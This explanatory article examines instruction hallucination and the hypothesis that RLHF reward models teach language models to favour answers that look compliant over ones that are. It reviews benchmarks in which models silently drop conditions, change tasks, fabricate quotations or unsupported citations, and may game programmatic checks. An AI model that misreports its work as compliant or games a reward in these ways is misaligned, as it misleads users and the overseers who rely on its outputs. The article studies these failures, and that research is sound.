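# Instruction hallucination and whether RLHF rewards apparent compliance

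## What instruction hallucination is and how human ratings train a model

Instruction hallucination occurs when a large language model's answer appears to follow an instruction but violates at least one of its requirements. The answer is usually fluent and on topic, and the fault becomes apparent only when someone checks the answer against each requirement. One proposed cause is training on human ratings. People compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, but those people may have had no practical way to check every requirement.

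Suppose a user supplies this short text:

> The Harrow Street footbridge opened in 1962. The city closed it on 4 March. An inspector had found rust in two of its cables. Repairs will cost £310,000. The city has set no date for reopening.

The instruction reads: "List only the claims the text states, as JSON with exactly five fields." (JSON is a format that stores data as named fields, each with a value.) This answer complies:

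```
{
  "opened": "1962",
  "closed": "4 March",
  "inspector_found": "rust in two cables",
  "repair_cost": "£310,000",
  "reopening_date": "none set"
}
```

This one does not:

```
{
  "name": "Harrow Street footbridge",
  "opened": "1962",
  "closed": "4 March",
  "reason_for_closure": "Rusted cables made the bridge unsafe",
  "repair_cost": "£310,000",
  "reopening_date": "Not yet announced"
}
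```

The non-compliant answer arguably looks better, because it opens with a title and explains why the bridge closed. But it has six fields, and it says that the bridge was unsafe and that the rust was the reason for the closure, when neither claim is in the text. The inference is probably right, so a reader who skims will make it too and miss that the text lacks it.

One of the two faults is much easier to find than the other. Anyone can count six fields in a couple of seconds, and a small program (a *programmatic check*) can do it with very little compute. To find the inferred reason, someone has to compare each value with the source, which could take an hour if the source were a forty-page inspection report.

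A *constraint* is a requirement in an instruction that can be tested separately. The footbridge instruction has three constraints: JSON, exactly five fields, and stated claims only. *Apparent compliance* is how well an answer seems, on a quick reading, to do what the user asked. The six-field answer meets only one of the three constraints but has high apparent compliance.

### What different authors mean by the term

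Authors disagree about the name and its scope. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, applies "instruction hallucination" to any failure to meet explicit constraints in a prompt: the wrong format, an ignored length limit, prohibited content, or an unanswered part of a question. Cherif distinguishes it from factual hallucination (a conflict with established facts) and faithfulness hallucination (a conflict with the supplied text, or a claim the text does not support). This definition is wider than the one above because the output does not have to look compliant. For example, it includes a 900-word answer to a request for 100 words, which is obviously not compliant. The composite score in *HalluScan* combines factual accuracy, semantic coherence and fabrication rate but does not include broken constraints, so it does not show how common instruction hallucination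 is.

Other taxonomies use the term "instruction inconsistency". *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into answers that perform the wrong type of task and answers that perform the right one but miss a requirement such as format, length, subject or tone. It puts unsupported additions in a separate class, "baseless information", under conflicts with the input text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also lists deviation from instructions separately from contextual inconsistency. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction inconsistency as a violation of explicit instructions and tests for each type of hallucination separately because one response can contain several.

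Some definitions are broader still. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) counts any divergence from the user's input as hallucination, along with contradictions of earlier context and of world knowledge. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any answer to a query *q* that falls outside the set *F(q)* of acceptable answers. Only answers that follow the instructions in *q* belong to *F(q)*, so an answer made up entirely of true statements can still fall outside it, which the paper calls a faithfulness hallucination. *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest and defines all hallucination as output that violates human instructions. It uses this definition because people also ask models for novels and counterfactual scenarios,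 where they want untrue content.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses "hallucination" in an older sense, to mean made-up information in a closed-domain task, where the answer should rest only on a supplied text. Raters answered separate yes/no questions about whether an output satisfied the constraints in the instruction and whether it contained a hallucination.

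Applied to the six-field answer, these definitions sort its two faults as follows.

| | The sixth field | The inferred reason for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Cherif | Instruction hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination, and arguably instruction hallucination too |
| Xu and colleagues | Task requirement inconsistency | Baseless information |
| Liu, Xue and colleagues | Instruction inconsistency | Context inconsistency, and arguably instruction inconsistency too |
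| Li and colleagues | Faithfulness hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination |
| Du and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unsatisfied constraint | Hallucination |

This sorting affects how to read the evidence, because a paper that reports a falling "hallucination rate" may have counted only errors like the inferred reason. In that case, the rate would not change if the model started adding a sixth field to every response.

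Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In medicine it means a perception without a stimulus, and *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) objects that language models have no awareness or subjective experience for the term to describe. *Confabulation* (2024) says some people now prefer "confabulation" because it does not imply sensory experience, is more considerate of people with mental health disorders, and does not suggest malice. "Confabulation" has no settled meaning either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist whatever the user changes at the time of use, such as the prompt or the random seed.

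*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that the user can observe, and separates it from planning errors and reward errors. A model could represent the five-field limit correctly and still produce six fields because training rewarded six. That would be a reward error under this definition, so if the explanation below is correct, "hallucination" is partly the wrong name for what it explains.

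This failure is distinct from factual error. If the footbridge actually opened in 1964, the compliant answer repeats a false date but still follows the instruction. Adding the inferred reason breaks the instruction even if the reason is true. The failure also differs from open refusal. If the model returned four fields with a note that it had found only four claims, it would break the instruction, but the user would see the problem and know to act on it.

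Ambiguity is harder to rule out. A JSON object with a single field called "claims" that holds five entries has one field on one reading and five on another, and both readings are fair. The set *F(q)* handles this by admitting several valid answers to an ambiguous query. A model that picks a fair reading the user did not have in mind has misunderstood the user, and that is a milder fault than passing over a requirement with only one reading. (A related term, intent hallucination, covers answers that omit or misread part of a query.)

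### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. The procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT is still the one that textbooks and reviews describe.

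The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The later steps all build on the resulting SFT model.

Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of *K* answers gives *K*(*K*−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers give 36. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are inconsistent when they assign a number to an answer, and that asking which of two answers is better avoids this problem.

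The InstructGPT researchers told raters to infer what the user intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. In training, they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers trained the reward model only on the raters' rankings and used the yes/no question about constraints only for evaluation.

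The rankings then train a *reward model*, a second language model that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number *r(x, y)*. The link between these numbers and human choices is an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) identifies as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

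$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that A wins, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. For a pair in which the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

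averaged over all the pairs. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the six-field footbridge answer and 30% the five-field one. The loss is smallest when σ of the difference equals 0.7, so a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the six-field answer a lead of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Nothing in the formula records why the 70% chose as they did. A rater who counted the fields and decided that the extra one was useful contributes the same term as a rater who never counted. (A real reward model will rarely meet the same pair many times. It has to pick up features that predict which answer wins across thousands of different prompts, and "looks complete" could be such a feature.)

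In the last stage the reward model stands in for the raters. The SFT model generates answers to new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels at all. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to increase

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

on average. Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and π with the superscript SFT is the same probability under the SFT model. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and β sets its strength. (InstructGPT's full objective also has a term that preserves performance on ordinary text.) *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a reason for the penalty: it keeps the model's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model met in its own training, where its scores are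 more likely to mean something.

A little algebra shows how much a modest preference can matter here. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective above, which real training only approximates, the odds between two answers would be

$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(A \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(B \mid x)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

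Suppose an SFT model gives the six-field and five-field answers equally often, and the six-field answer has the lead of 0.85 from the 70/30 split. With β = 1, the trained model favours six fields by 7 to 3, the same ratio as the raters. With β = 0.5 the ratio is about 5.4 to 1, and with β = 0.1 it is nearly 4,800 to 1. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

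Developers have since modified this process. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as a standard alternative for open-weight models. DPO trains the model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The review also covers Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles, so a language model does much of the judging that people did before. Both methods still depend on a person or a model noticing when an answer breaks a constraint.

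### The hypothesis in four links

RLHF could in principle push either way. As Cherif notes, it can reduce hallucination when raters penalize unsupported claims, and it can increase answers that agree with a user's false premise so as to appear helpful. The hypothesis that RLHF rewards apparent compliance is a claim about what raters fail to penalize, and it breaks into four links:

1. Checking cost: it takes a rater more time and effort to verify that an answer meets every constraint than to judge whether it looks complete.
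2. Rater preference: because of that cost, raters sometimes prefer a complete-looking answer that breaks a constraint to a plainer one that meets them all.
3. Reward learning: the reward model picks up this preference and gives higher scores to answers of the complete-looking kind.
4. Amplification: optimization against the reward model makes such answers more common than they were in the SFT model.

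All four have to hold for the explanation to work. They can hold even if RLHF improves instruction following overall, and raters did judge InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at meeting explicit constraints. If the explanation is right, the remaining failures should be concentrated where checking takes the most effort. It would therefore account for the inferred reason for the closure much better than for the sixth field, since a rater can count six fields at a glance. If models add surplus fields as readily as unsupported inferences, either raters skip even the easy checks or something other than the effort of checking is causing the failures.

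There are three main alternatives to the explanation that RLHF rewards apparent compliance. The model may be unable to do what the instruction demands, for instance because it loses count in a long output, in which case changing the raters would not help. It may be repeating habits from pretraining or SFT. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) suggests this happens when models ignore a prompt's explicit redefinition of a symbol and use the ordinary meaning. Or the instruction may be ambiguous, and the model may have followed a reasonable reading that differs from the evaluator's.

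Du and colleagues list versions of all three explanations. They tested the habit explanation with a task in which a model had to reason from false statements such as "Insulator can conduct electricity". Pretraining makes such sentences improbable, but the instruction requires the model to accept them. This kind of conflict was significantly related to the rate of failure. Since it can arise without human raters, the hypothesis cannot explain every case. The hypothesis is still compatible with its rivals, because raters could fail to penalize a habit from SFT, which optimization then amplifies.

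### What could test each link

The effort of checking is the easiest to study directly. Researchers can time raters and score their accuracy on answers with known faults, separately for instructions about counts, formats and limits on content. Language models that act as judges are a rough analogue for human raters. Liu, Xue and colleagues asked models whether a response broke its instructions, and the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol reached 78.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best of five cheaper classifiers reached 71.1%, and this gap was the widest among the five hallucination types they tested. So spotting a broken instruction is not trivial even for a recent model that is shown the instruction. But the items for this type came from a single dataset, and the experiment had no human raters, who, unlike models, get tired and work under time pressure.

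Testing rater preference requires pairs of answers that match in content and polish, except that one breaks a constraint. A preference for the faulty answer does not show that raters missed the breach, because they may have seen it and not minded. To tell these apart, an experiment could give some raters a programmatic check or more time and see whether their choices change. If they do, the original preference came from how hard it was to check the answers. If informed raters still choose the six-field answer, they like the sixth field, and better checking tools would not fix the problem.

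A researcher can test reward learning by scoring the same pairs with a reward model and seeing which answer scores higher. But a reward model can also prefer long or tidy answers for reasons unrelated to unchecked constraints, so a better test would compare two reward models, one trained on hurried comparisons and the other on comparisons from raters with checking tools.

Testing amplification requires using programmatic checks to count breaches by the same model before and after optimization. Comparing a base model with a finished product would mix the effects of SFT and RLHF. If the SFT model already adds the sixth field just as often, habit is enough to explain the error. If the rate climbs during optimization, and climbs further with a smaller β, the reward is the likelier cause. If the model is unable to comply, the breaches should persist even when a programmatic check supplies the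 reward and compliance is the only way to earn it, although models can game such checks too. If the instruction may be ambiguous, researchers can rewrite it until independent readers agree on what it requires, then count the breaches again.

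## Added claims and dropped conditions

Someone has to compare the footbridge answer with its source to find the inferred reason, and compare a list of Spanish explorers with the request to notice that it includes a Portuguese one. Most of the evidence on added claims and dropped conditions comes from tests of finished chatbots.

### Stated, entailed and plausible claims

A reader has to decide what the text contains before deciding whether a claim adds to it. The footbridge text, for example, includes the sentence "An inspector had found rust in two of its cables."

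| Claim | Relation to the sentence |
|---|---|
| An inspector found rust in two of the bridge's cables. | Stated |
| The bridge has at least two cables. | Entailed: it must be true if the sentence is true |
| The rust made the bridge unsafe. | Merely plausible: it fits the sentence but could be false |

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) defines entailment the same way. Read strictly, an instruction to list only *stated* claims excludes the claim about at least two cables. Most tests of added claims would accept it because they flag only content that the source doesn't support. These tests therefore undercount breaches of a "stated only" instruction, though few users would mind the breaches they miss.

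Metropolitansky and Larson study claim extraction, in which a model splits a long text into short claims that a fact-checker can verify one at a time. They compared their method, Claimify, with three others on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. All four methods used GPT-4o but differed in their prompts and steps. The source sentence and its context entailed 99.2% of the claims from VeriScore, 99.0% from Claimify, 96.6% from SAFE and 89.1% from DnD. The same model therefore added unsupported content to between about one claim in a hundred and one in nine, depending on the method. This suggests that GPT-4o was able to stay within a text, at least when the text was a few sentences long.

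Caution can have a cost, however. VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details in the source sentences, against 88% for Claimify. The entailment figures also come from a GPT-4o judge, which disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80 claims, so the smaller gaps between methods may not mean much. (An off-the-shelf entailment model did worse, with 32 or 12 disagreements depending on its configuration.)

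Claimify also puts inferred content in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." A reader can then see what the model added and decide whether to trust it. An answer with marked additions might still break a "stated only" instruction, but the brackets would make the violation visible.

### Unsupported claims about documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested chatbots on a task that a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five queries, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about details of particular court cases. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and on NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from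 uploaded documents. They used only the two smaller sets with ChatGPT, running GPT-5, because it accepted at most 100 documents. One of the researchers checked every sentence in the 40 responses.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both Gemini and ChatGPT and 13% for NotebookLM. (The paper's results list 10 responses for Gemini and 15 for ChatGPT. These counts appear to be swapped, but the percentages are the same either way.) The errors clustered, with affected Gemini responses averaging four each.

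The tools rarely got names or numbers wrong. More often they described a source in ways that nothing in it supported, such as calling an article "written for a general audience" or a filing "intended for legal practitioners". They also dropped attributions, turning a senator's opinion at a hearing into a statement of fact about the dangers of TikTok. In a few cruder errors, the tools fabricated quotations, and ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

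Unsupported descriptions of a source are unusually hard to check. A reader can look up a date in a filing, but may have to read the whole filing to confirm that nothing in it supports the description "intended for legal practitioners". The description is also probably true, so the reader has little reason to doubt it, and it makes the response look more thorough. If raters reward what they cannot easily check, we would expect this kind of error to survive training. But people often mention a document's intended audience when they write about it, so a model could have picked up the habit from ordinary text.

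Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional, which seems right for a study with one topic, one annotator and 40 responses. NotebookLM's advantage is based on two faulty responses out of 15. The study also compares whole products, so it cannot isolate the effect of citations.

### Overgeneralized summaries

A summary can also go beyond its source by broadening a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It classed conclusions as generalized if they described a whole category without a quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

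One abstract concluded that two specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide were better than placebo at improving glycaemic control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. This claim is too broad partly because it leaves out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period. It also adds a claim about safety that the original conclusion did not make.

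Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One only asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. Twenty of the abstracts already had such conclusions.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
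| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The accuracy prompt made generalized conclusions more common in every model that received it except Claude. Across all the abstract summaries, it multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), a result that only just passed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.020 against 0.025). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the models may not have treated broad wording as inaccurate, since "dulaglutide is effective" may well be true. In either case, a user who asked for accuracy would have more reason to trust the summary, even though it was more likely to overgeneralize.

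Summaries can be short without overgeneralizing. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in expert-written summaries of the same 100 full-length medical articles. The experts were writing for other experts, though, and summaries from a university press office might have overgeneralized more.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that RLHF may be one cause, because raters may give lower scores to answers that hedge or are precise but complicated, which teaches models to sound confident and widely applicable. As support, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because a preview model may have had as much preference training as any other. The Claude results are evidence against a simple version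 of the explanation, since Anthropic also trains its models on preferences, yet their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

The effect of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, also fits the hypothesis poorly. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable word, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. This suggests that the narrower wording was often more probable, whereas strong amplification should have made the broader wording more probable. But only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0, and the researchers ran their newest models in March 2025.

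### What grounding benchmarks measure

A grounding benchmark gives a model a document and scores whether the document supports the model's response. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, comes closest to a test of instruction hallucination. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document and no outside knowledge, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that the benchmark has 1,719 examples and that language-model judges assess eligibility separately from grounding. The eligibility check stops a model from scoring well with an answer that is fully supported but too thin to meet the request.

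The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported content when summarizing a private set of articles. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives the March 2026 rates as 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand and depend on how well an automatic detector finds unsupported content. Vectara's paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, acknowledges the limits of such detectors and introduces a judge that uses human-labelled examples.

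A narrower test gave lower error rates for some models. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) used 204 questions to test whether models would make up evidence for a metric missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but in an agentic set-up, so its score is not directly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 3% of the time here, compared with about 10% on Vectara's summaries. The two tests differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but missing information may be easier to detect when the prompt is a question about that one item than when it is an open request for a summary.

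Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that grounding scores may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate, because staying within a supplied text is partly a matter of following instructions. The model has to work out what the text supports and leave out whatever else it knows. Suppose a model adds the correct length of the Harrow Street footbridge, which it learned in training. A grounding benchmark counts this as an error, and it does break an instruction to use only the text, but it is not a hallucination under Fan and colleagues' definition because the model's stored knowledge supports it.

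Research on instruction hallucination aims to measure how often a model fails to restrict itself to the document, but misreadings of the document also count as errors. A 10% error rate could consist entirely of true facts added from memory or entirely of misread sentences. Researchers could start to separate the two by asking the model, after it answers, to mark which of its claims the document supports. If it correctly marks its additions as unsupported, it was probably able to read the document but didn't restrict its answer to it.

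Fan and colleagues' own benchmark also depends on an instruction to support factual claims with citations. Its questions cover law, medicine, research and coding. On the research questions, the researchers scored separately whether the cited source was correct and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
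| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With web search, nearly all the references were correct, but GPT-5.2's sources did not support about half of its claims. These answers have high apparent compliance because a reader who clicks on a link finds a real and relevant paper. Checking the content takes much longer, and two postgraduate students spent around ten hours on just over 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first. This fits the prediction that failures concentrate where checking takes more work. But Fan and colleagues say some of the failures occurred because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved.

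### Dropped conditions

An answer can also fail by leaving out part of the request. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a benchmark in which models write long texts from a supplied list of claims. In six of its eight tasks, a good response must include every claim on the list and add no others.

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, ACL 2025) studies answers that drop conditions stated in the request. It treats a query as a set of constraints and uses the term *intent hallucination* for cases where a model answers as if that set were different. In an *omission*, the model ignores a constraint. For example, GPT-4o included Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal, in a list of explorers from Spain. In a *misinterpretation*, the model responds to something that the query does not contain. For example, when a user requested a summary but supplied no article,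 GPT-4o made one up and summarized it.

Their test set, FaithQA, has 20,068 queries. The omission part contains 3,000 factual questions with several conditions and 2,000 requests for stories and poems. Each of the remaining 15,068 queries needs several supplied texts, and the researchers removed one. The model should notice the gap, then ask for the missing text or decline.

To score a response, a language model (GPT-4o) splits the query into constraints and sorts them into three groups. Mandatory constraints concern place, time, subject and action. Important ones concern qualifiers and quantities. Everything else is optional, including exclusions. The judge then decides whether the response *y* satisfies each constraint *c*, with *S(c, y)* equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The Constraint Score is

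$$CS(q,y) = 10 \times \frac{\sum_g \alpha_g \sum_{c \in C_g(q)} S(c,y)}{\sum_g \alpha_g\,|C_g(q)|}$$

where *g* ranges over the three groups and $\alpha_g$ is the weight of each group. A response is "perfect" if it scores 10.

The weighting could hide the fault in the footbridge answer. "Only the claims the text states" is an exclusion, so it would probably count as optional. Suppose the weights were 3, 2 and 1, and a query had two mandatory constraints, one important and one optional. A response that broke only the optional constraint would score 10 × 8/9, or about 8.9, just below the 9 that the paper treats as strong adherence. The rate of perfect responses avoids this problem.

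Hao and colleagues checked the Constraint Score against human scores for 1,000 responses. Its mean squared error was 0.50, against 4.72 when a language model gave each response a single overall rating. This comparison somewhat favours the Constraint Score, because the human annotators also scored the responses constraint by constraint. The overall ratings were 0.73 points too low on average. If judging by overall impression favours apparent compliance, we would expect them to be too high, but this judge was a language model and may not err as a hurried person does.

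The researchers tested seven models from 2024 on samples of 150 questions. The table shows the share of perfect responses to the factual questions, averaged over the topics of culture, history and technology.

| Model | Four or fewer conditions | More than four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 30% |
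| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 12% |

Hao and colleagues say that the rate of perfect responses "consistently declines" as the number of conditions increases, which is a little too strong. Llama 3 70B improved, and the rate rose in 5 of the 21 combinations of model and topic. It fell in the other 16, so the general direction is still clear. This is unsurprising, since a response with more conditions to meet has more ways to fail.

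Models did much worse when a required text was missing. No model exceeded 29% perfect responses on any of these tasks, and the best model reached only 11% on the task of summarizing and comparing articles. Some models silently changed the task. They were supposed to judge how well a response used an article to answer a query, but when one of these three texts was missing, they judged how well the response summarized the article instead.

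Fact-checking would miss many of these failures. For example, an explorer on the list may have sailed around the world but not come from the country the question specified. Between 84% and 98% of Llama 3 8B's faulty answers to the factual questions were factually accurate, depending on the topic and the number of conditions. For GPT-4o, the range was 30% to 64%.

Some answers that break a condition also suggest that the model did not simply overlook it. GPT-4o's entry for Magellan includes both his birth in Portugal and his voyage under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues found that models often gave an answer, especially a famous one, with a note that it might not fully satisfy the query. Such notes make the breach easier to spot, so these answers appear less compliant than a bare list of names would.

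### How often, but not why

These tests all used fully trained models, so the results measure how often the models fail but cannot identify which stage of training caused the failures. Hao and colleagues attribute the preference for famous explorers to the frequency of famous names in training text, which would mean it came from pretraining. They attribute the failures on missing articles to difficulty with long inputs, which would mean the cause is limited ability. Models could also give the same responses because raters had rewarded confident lists or complete-looking summaries.

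Testing whether RLHF causes these errors requires comparing one model before and after RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues did for made-up content in InstructGPT's closed-domain answers. Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Claude's summaries stayed closer to the abstracts than ChatGPT's did, but the two models differ in their pretraining data and example answers as well as their raters.

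## Wrong counts, extra fields and broken formats

A program can find the sixth field in the footbridge answer, count the words in a summary or search a text for a banned letter, so researchers can measure these departures far more easily than unsupported claims. The results help test two alternatives to the RLHF explanation: that models are unable to comply, and that they fall back on habits.

### From IFEval to IFBench

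The benchmark IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) made programmatic checks the usual way to test instruction following. It has 541 English prompts and 25 types of constraint, including length and format. But *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) points out that these prompts typically combine at most three constraints. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow eight at once.

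Models have also overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, as Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) showed by testing them on new constraints in IFBench. (Another benchmark with the same name tests reward models.) This counts against the claim that models simply cannot comply, since practice on a type of constraint evidently helps. Part of the rise in IFEval scores may also reflect practice on those 25 types.

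### Many constraints at once

Vasileva tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on prompts with between 1 and 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types. In a typical prompt, the model had to write a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program first removed contradictory combinations, and other programs checked each response against every constraint in its prompt. A response succeeded only if it met all of them.

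The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which a model met all of them less than half the time.

| Model | Pass rate with one constraint | Pass rate per constraint with eight | Full success falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 66% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 30% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80% | 50% | 3 |
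| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 12% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 43% | 2 |

For 12 of the 15 models, the share of responses that met every constraint fell below half with three constraints or fewer. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses.

Some of this gap is plain arithmetic. If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, and its failures are independent of one another, it meets all ten with probability

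$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So a model that almost never breaks any particular constraint would still break at least one in 40% of its answers. In Vasileva's data, the average compliance rate per constraint also falls as constraints are added, closely following 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1) for *k* constraints.

Failures on different constraints tend to occur together, though only weakly. Vasileva calls them nearly independent because the average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.067, where 0 means no association. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, and weak correlations across that many pairs add up. If failures were independent, each model's chance of meeting all eight constraints would be its per-constraint success rate raised to the eighth power. Averaged over the 15 models, that predicts full success in about 1.5% of responses, roughly a quarter of the actual 5.7%.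 The same pattern appears in a test of GPT-5.5 with six constraints. It met each one 86% of the time, so independence predicts 40% full success, but it met all six at least 50% of the time.

Failures therefore cluster more than the independence claim suggests, partly because a refusal breaks almost every constraint at once. Two constraints may also depend on the same feature, so that a wrong sentence count also ruins an acrostic in which each sentence must begin with a given letter. Some prompts also get easier constraints than others, which raises the average success rate even if failures within a prompt are independent.

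*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten models on questions about short videos, and its results fit better with the assumption that constraints fail independently. GPT-5.4 met 87.2% of individual constraints and met all the constraints in 52.0% of instructions. The paper's failure counts imply an average of about five constraints per instruction, so independent failures would give a success rate of about 50% (0.872 to the fifth power). Three-quarters of GPT-5.4's failed answers broke exactly one constraint, often by going slightly over a word limit, breaking a JSON rule or adding a detail that the instruction excluded. Such an answer looks compliant because nearly everything in it is right.

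### What models give up when they cannot meet every constraint

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". All 15 models tended to make the same choices:

- They kept the required word 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompt, and respected the banned letter 0% to 7% of the time.
- They obeyed a ban on digits 84% to 91% of the time and almost never supplied the numbers that another constraint required.
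- They alternated long and short sentences 56% of the time, and made each sentence longer than the last 7% of the time.

When a prompt had many constraints that could not all be met, the models mostly ignored exact word counts and obeyed bans on a single word. Some of these comparisons rest on only three prompts, so the broad ordering is more reliable than the percentages.

A user can accept a dropped constraint if the model mentions it. Xu and colleagues gave models 100 instructions that contained conflicts, with no hint that anything was wrong. The models usually carried out a part that looked feasible without pointing out the conflict.

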